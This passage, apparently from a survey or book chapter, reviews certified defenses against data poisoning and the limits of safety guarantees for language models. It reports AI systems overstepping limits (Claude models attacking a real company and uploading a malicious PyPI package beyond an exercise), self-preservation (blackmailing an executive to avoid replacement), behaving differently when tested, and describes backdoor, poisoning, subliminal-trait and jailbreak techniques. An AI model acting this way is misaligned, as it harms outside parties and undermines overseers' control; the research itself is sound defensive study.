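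Certifying the same tolerance with much less data may be impossible. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean samples to predict accurately, then a training set of N samples can tolerate only on the order of N/n bad ones. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if it uses the most data-efficient learner, because N samples can be split into about N/n parts that are each large enough to train an accurate model. More data-efficient learners would therefore help more than better voting rules.

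### Votes on actions

A policy's actions determine which states it reaches next, so one changed vote can alter the rest of a run. *COPA* (Wu, Li et al., 2022) extends voting to this case by splitting the dataset into parts, keeping each recorded run whole, and training a policy on each part.

Suppose 30 of 50 policies vote to brake, 15 to steer and 5 to accelerate. Changing seven votes cannot alter the decision, but changing eight could make the car steer, and changing 13 could make it accelerate. To bound the total reward, the method follows every action the attacker could cause in each state and reports the lowest total reward on any resulting path. This requires a finite list of actions and an environment without randomness.

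Wu and colleagues note that votes can be close in the states where a mistake does the most harm, such as when the ball nears the paddle in the video game Pong. Pooling votes over several recent steps helped in Freeway, a game where good actions change slowly. Voting on each step separately was often better in the game Breakout and in simulated highway driving.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed both restrictions with differential privacy. Their training method adds random noise, so that changing a few samples has little effect on the probability of learning any particular policy. If the total reward lies between 0 and b and averages J after training on the original data, then after poisoning it averages at least

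e^(−c)·(J − b·δ)

c and δ measure how far the poisoned samples can shift those probabilities. With J = 80, b = 100, c = 0.69 and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed average is about 39.5.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, the certified loss of performance stayed within 50 percent with up to 7 percent of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008 percent for COPA. This is again an average, so a policy could keep half its reward while failing completely in a rare, critical state. They therefore also certify individual actions.

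### Votes on text

Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token and add the winner to the text before voting on the next, so a passage is no more secure than its least secure token.

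They also certify that an attacker cannot cause a specified harmful output. This is often easier than ruling out every change to the output, since most changes in wording are harmless.

In one test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a billion-parameter model on each. The copies then voted on which software tool to use for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent, to cause a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer, while a single model took 0.3 seconds.

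The guarantees were much shorter for open-ended answers. With preference data split into 20 parts, simple voting certified on average about the first six tokens against any change from one bad sample, and less than one token against nine bad samples. For a specified unsafe answer, the certified length was 20 to 25 tokens against one bad sample and 8 to 9 tokens against nine.

Voting did better against an actual attack than these worst-case figures suggest. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 percent of the preference data, the attack's highest success rate was 49 percent against a single model and 6 percent against the vote. However, all the voting models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could affect them all. A certificate for the fine-tuning data does not cover such a backdoor.

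### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to describe attacks on pretraining by the share of the data that an attacker controls, for example 0.1 percent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. Some of the smallest models got only about 6 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

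The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. If the attack had required 0.1 percent of those tokens, it would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed how many bad samples were needed to produce this behavior. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 bad samples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent. That was at least 5 percent of the smallest data set but less than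 0.1 percent of the largest.

Coverage helps explain why clean data gave so little protection. Ordinary text never contains the trigger, so only the attacker's documents show the model how to respond to it, however small their share. Collecting more data from the open web therefore lowers the share of bad documents without making the attack harder, and it gives an attacker more places to plant them.

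Tests of average quality are unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how much worse models predict clean text as the poisoned share ε of the training data grows. They prove that if the training objective depends smoothly on ε, the damage is generally proportional to ε². Poisoning shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near its minimum the loss rises with the square of a small shift. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth therefore cuts the damage to a hundredth. In their training runs, the damage followed a power law with a non-integer exponent, which they attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. Neither result covers how a model behaves after a trigger.

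### Do the results extend to other behaviors?

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviors, and Souly and colleagues left open whether complex ones need more bad samples. They also did not show that their pretraining attacks persist through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested both points with models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned the pretraining text to plant a backdoor, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

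With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived all later training. When the trigger was text that can occur in ordinary requests, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 93 percent of test prompts, compared with 52 percent for the middle size and 13 percent for the smallest. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on standard benchmarks.

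A rare string was a much weaker trigger. In a single training run of the largest model, the backdoor succeeded 20 percent of the time when 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned, and 1.4 percent of the time with 2,500 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for a far more reliable backdoor, so 250 is not a universal threshold. But Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so their experiment doesn't show whether the number or the share of bad documents matters for complex behaviors.

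Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In an experiment from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model told to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered in German to 72 percent of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the others. With that much clean data, the attack still needed at least about 500 bad samples.

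The probable reason is that the number task and the name always occur together in the bad samples, so the learner can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the learned behavior on a scale from 0 to 1 is

1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

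Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and q measures how similar their tasks are. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the name, respectively. With q = 1 and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned samples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean samples are added. The model doesn't explain every result, since in some other experiments enough poisoned samples worked without clean data.

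A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore miss the danger. The voting certificate still holds, because it assumes that one bad sample can control the model trained on the part of the data that contains it.

### Defenses without a certificate

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments with Llama, enough clean data reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples that directly corrected the language switch greatly reduced it, but a developer has to know which behavior to correct. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted persisted through three stages of clean training that did not target them.

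Voting at the scale of pretraining would require much smaller models. To tolerate 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on all the data.

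For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check actions before they run, for example by limiting the agent's permissions or asking a person to confirm risky commands. A trigger can look like ordinary text, but the agent still has to issue the harmful command, and a check can block that command.

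## Which premises fail for language models, and what guarantees remain?

A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as its state and the next token as its action. A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, selects the token. Developers fit the weights to demonstrations and feedback, so the informativity test also applies to language models. But the control results depend on premises that are much harder to defend for text than for machines.

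| Premise | For a controlled machine | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | A few unknown numbers describe the system | Billions of weights describe the policy |
| Goal | Stability or an allowed set, written as a formula | "Safe" answers |
| Coverage | Data span the state space or form a net | Training prompts resemble what users will send |
| Locality | Data on one region have a known effect elsewhere | Training on one topic leaves other topics alone |
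| Test conditions | The machine reacts the same way in a trial | The model acts the same way in a test |

### Many networks fit the same data

A linear system has so few unknowns that n + m independent transitions identify it. Training data constrain a network's weights far less, and networks that fit the same data can behave differently on other inputs.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The data contained 90 questions with answers Adolf Hitler might have given, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, and 3,000 ordinary examples. Every example came with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, which was meant to stop the persona from appearing without that instruction. This worked in nine of the ten runs. But when given the instruction "When roleplaying,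 be funny!", those nine models called themselves Hitler at rates ranging from 0 to 90 percent.

The log-size bound for behavior cloning, ln(|Π|/δ)/N for N demonstrations and a class Π of candidate policies, gives a worst-case estimate of how much data would rule out such differences. Joshi and colleagues suggest counting 32 bits for each 32-bit parameter. A billion parameters then allow 2^(32 billion) networks, a number whose natural logarithm is about 22 billion. For an error rate of 1 percent, the bound requires about 2.2 trillion demonstrations. Their theorem for classes of rewards has a larger constant and would require about 35 trillion.

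Fine-tuning sets often contain only a few thousand examples. With 6,000 examples, the simple upper bound on the error rate is 3.7 million, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The usual reply is that real networks generalize much better than this count implies. The count allows training to return any network that fits the data, but actual training heavily favors some networks over others. One way to use this preference is to measure how far the trained network can be compressed. If a code chosen before anyone looks at the data can describe the network in k bits, then 0.69k replaces ln|Π| in the bound. Suppose a developer starts from a fixed pretrained model and can describe everything that fine-tuning changed in 10,000 bits. An error rate of 1 percent then takes about 700,000 demonstrations instead of 2.2 trillion.

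In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used compression to get the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. For a model the size of GPT-2, they guaranteed that its top guess for the next token is wrong at most about 96 percent of the time. That is a weak guarantee, but it is better than random guessing among some 50,000 tokens, which is wrong 99.998 percent of the time. Their follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), treated each token instead of each document as a data point and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

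So the vacuous count doesn't rule out tighter bounds for the model class. But these newer bounds concern average prediction on text from the training distribution, and a model can predict ordinary text well and still give a dangerous answer to an unusual request.

### A goal without a formula

Stability is a condition on eigenvalues. Nobody has written down a comparable condition that separates safe text from unsafe text, and it could not depend on the answer alone, because the same answer can betray one user and help another. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) built two sets of training data with the same insecure code in the answers. In one set, users asked for ordinary help and got code with hidden security holes. In the other, they asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

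Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) had two models score the same 100 text completions for alignment. The judges' agreement was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer could adopt one judge's verdict as the formal goal, but a proof would then also certify answers that the judge wrongly approved.

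Task instructions also leave limits unstated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a secret. The exercises were supposed to run offline, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. None of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a name like the target's, recognized it was real, and attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

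### Nearby prompts, different behavior

A covering net requires a measure of distance under which nearby situations lead to similar behavior. For prompts, the obvious candidates are the number of changed words and the difference in meaning, but neither meets this requirement in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. Twenty percent were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The fine-tuned model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful when the person was bored on a fishing trip. It also gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 percent were harmful when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

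If we measure the distance between prompts by the number of changed words, the fishing example alone requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 8.7 percentage points per word. With a constant that large, a perfectly safe record on one prompt gives no guarantee for prompts that differ from it by 12 words.

Measuring the distance between prompts by their meaning works no better. In the role-playing experiment, the Hitler persona also appeared in many answers when the instruction was *never* to adopt an unexpected character. This instruction meant the opposite of the training instruction but was worded similarly.

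A useful measure of distance might exist inside the network. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on test prompts before fine-tuning it on narrow data. These activations helped predict how well aligned the model's answers to those prompts would be after fine-tuning, which could help a developer decide where to look for trouble. A certificate would also require an upper limit on how much behavior can change over a given distance, which can't be derived from a correlation alone.

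People who want harmful answers also choose their prompts after the developer has finished testing. Suppose one in a million rewordings of a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 random rewordings will almost certainly miss them all, but an attacker who tries a million will probably find one and can then reuse or share it. Attackers can also do better than random tries by building on near misses.

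Developers can run such searches themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared an automated system with rewards programs it ran between April and September and met the goal in October. Finding and repairing failures makes the next one harder to find, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none remain, because the next attacker may search differently.

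### Narrow data with broad effects

In a Lipschitz certificate, a recorded transition limits what can happen at nearby states but tells us little about distant ones. But a language model uses the same weights for every topic, so training on one topic can change its behavior on all the others.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. The model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20 percent of its answers to eight questions that the researchers had selected to show the effect were misaligned, compared with 6 percent for 48 questions fixed in advance. The researchers called this broad change emergent misalignment. It didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had asked for.

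Later work found the same effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts work in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the effect. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of one column and one row, so a change with a very short description can still affect behavior on many topics. Fine-tuning on text other than code can also affect the code a model writes. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI-written code, reports that fine-tuning on ordinary online comments made models write code that still worked but was less secure, and that toxic comments made this worse.

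Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect is by repeating the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model's alignment after training on insecure code with its alignment after training on secure code, since any fine-tuning can do some damage. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both of their training runs, and three more showed it in one run out of two.

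Emergent misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, with no significant loss of alignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided emergent misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard it as an avoidable result of training for too long.

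Stopping training early is good practical advice, but the developer has to detect the misalignment to know when to stop. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem with mixed data. When 20 percent of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers asked for the answers as Python strings, 22 percent were misaligned.

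Further training on good data helped more. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code alone, training it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation brought its misaligned answers close to zero on the standard questions. When the prompt used the coding format, the rate was 0.4 percent, about ten times as high. The newer GPT-4.1, trained on the apparently harmless control of insecure code for teaching, gave 7 percent misaligned answers when the test questions also mentioned preparing a class.

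### Can harmless-looking data carry a trait?

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader of the training data would notice that the code was bad, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found an effect that such a reader could not have noticed. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before fine-tuning.

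Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through the numbers. In this experiment, the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of a set of neutral questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and students of well-behaved teachers gave them to fewer than 1 percent of the questions.

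A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this can happen. Suppose its number lists depend on w₁ + w₂ and its liking for owls depends on w₁. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and the instruction to love owls has the same effect as moving the teacher to (1, 0). The number lists show only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (0, 1) would satisfy this without any liking for owls, so the data are not informative about owls. But gradient descent, the usual training method, changes both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), so the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls from data that never mention them.

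This depends on a shared starting point. In a different network, other weights might produce the number lists, and fitting the lists would then not affect the student's preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally failed to transfer between different base models. They also proved that when teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher. The conditions for transfer can be complicated, since in the previous section's German-speaking models the trait appeared only after clean data had been added.

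For certification, this means that inspecting each training example is not enough. A developer also needs to know which model produced it.

### Does a model behave the same way in a test?

A pendulum swings the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but a language model may not behave the same way, because language models are trained on a lot of text about AI testing and often recognize a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It did so in 55 percent of runs when it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent when it stated that it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference.

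A tester can't exclude every run in which a model recognizes a test just by discarding the runs in which it mentions one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it never wrote this.

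The cybersecurity incidents show the opposite danger, a model that treats reality as a test. Claude Mythos 5 had been told it had no internet access, but it reached the real internet and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning described the internet as a simulation.

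Anthropic first took this reasoning at face value but later withdrew that conclusion. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, piece by piece, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence as real after only 1 percent of its actions. The researchers then replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent without the added signs. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays, as often as before.

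When told unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet, the model dropped its original plan in every replay, although in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model at once in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. A test that starts each case from a clean conversation would not reveal this difference.

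Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. The company has since built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do on the real internet.

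### What can developers still certify?

Because text consists of discrete tokens, the exponential growth of imitation errors in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* doesn't apply to language models, whose errors compound at most polynomially. This removes one obstacle to learning long answers from demonstrations, but the premises about model class and coverage are still needed.

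Other certificates cover small edits to a prompt. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a filter by adding meaningless tokens at the end. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) runs the filter on the whole prompt and on every version with the last 1 to 20 tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. If an attacker added at most 20 tokens, one version is the original request, so the attack can't lower the detection rate below the filter's rate on harmful requests without added tokens. With Llama 2 as the filter, this rate was 92 percent, and 94 percent of safe prompts still passed.

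The proof holds whichever tokens the attacker adds. But if the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere in what becomes a 100-token prompt, the filter has to check 166,751 versions. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the whole request.

A proof can also cover a whole network if the network is small. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied tiny language models trained to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. A shorter proof must use knowledge of how the network works, for instance that it attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most.

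One study tested 102 kinds of proof on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but a better understanding of how the models worked made up for part of the loss. The main obstacle was the small irregularities in every trained network. A proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst possible way unless someone can explain why they don't. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so proofs can't check every input and have to rely on such explanations.

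Certifying the format of a model's output is much easier. At every step, an ordinary program can work out which tokens can still lead to a valid output and set the probability of all others to zero. If a model that controls a heating system can output only a whole number from 16 to 24, no prompt, poisoned document or random seed can make it request 60 degrees. This guarantee needs no training data, because it holds for every network in the model class. It doesn't ensure that the chosen temperature is sensible, so it is useful mainly where every permitted output is tolerable.

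The tools that a model uses or writes can be certified separately from the model. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to take experts years. A small program can check a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. The certificate covers only the library, so the model's own behavior remains uncertified.

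### Can inspecting a model replace data?

In one respect, a language model's developer knows more than a control engineer faced with an unknown system, because the developer has every weight of the trained network and can compute its response to any given prompt. But the developer has no way to derive from the weights a statement about all the prompts that nobody has tried. If researchers could derive one, it would not matter how well the data covered those prompts.

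Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued a full account of this kind. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift toward work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what models write may reveal less and less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that translate activations into text now support Anthropic's production monitors, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

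Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about understanding whole networks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. Ordinary improvements to the architecture made at least 99 percent of them easy to interpret, without a larger model or different training data. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and reports that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters.

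If that is right, it would help with the kind of proof Gross and colleagues attempted, but would not complete one. A description of what a neuron usually responds to doesn't establish what it does in rare cases, which a certificate also has to bound. Activation-based monitors have a related limitation. Measuring how often they miss bad behavior takes examples of bad behavior, which again raises the question of whether the examples cover enough cases. For now, inspection is better at adding evidence about particular cases than at replacing data.

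### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers still want to base AI safety on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes how actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the AI's plan meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it does. The verifier checks the plan, so the network that proposes it can stay opaque and no one has to prove anything about its billions of weights.

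The difficulty is then in the other parts. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and that for the most serious threats nobody has a world model detailed enough to connect the symbols to reality. Proving that a new DNA molecule is harmless, for example, would require a model of how it interacts with a human body and measurements of that body that nobody can make. Proponents reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty and that AI can help build it.

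Since then, AI has made proofs much easier to produce, which weakens the old objection that verification takes too much expert labor, but it has not done the same for specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification, and that choosing these has become the bottleneck. For example, a payment program may provably never create or lose money and still send it to the wrong person. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification work, but the point doesn't depend on their interests.

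The two sides disagree less about narrow applications. A DNA synthesis machine could provably refuse every order that contains a sequence from a fixed list of known pathogens, since this only requires comparing strings. The proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, because whether a sequence is dangerous depends on biology.
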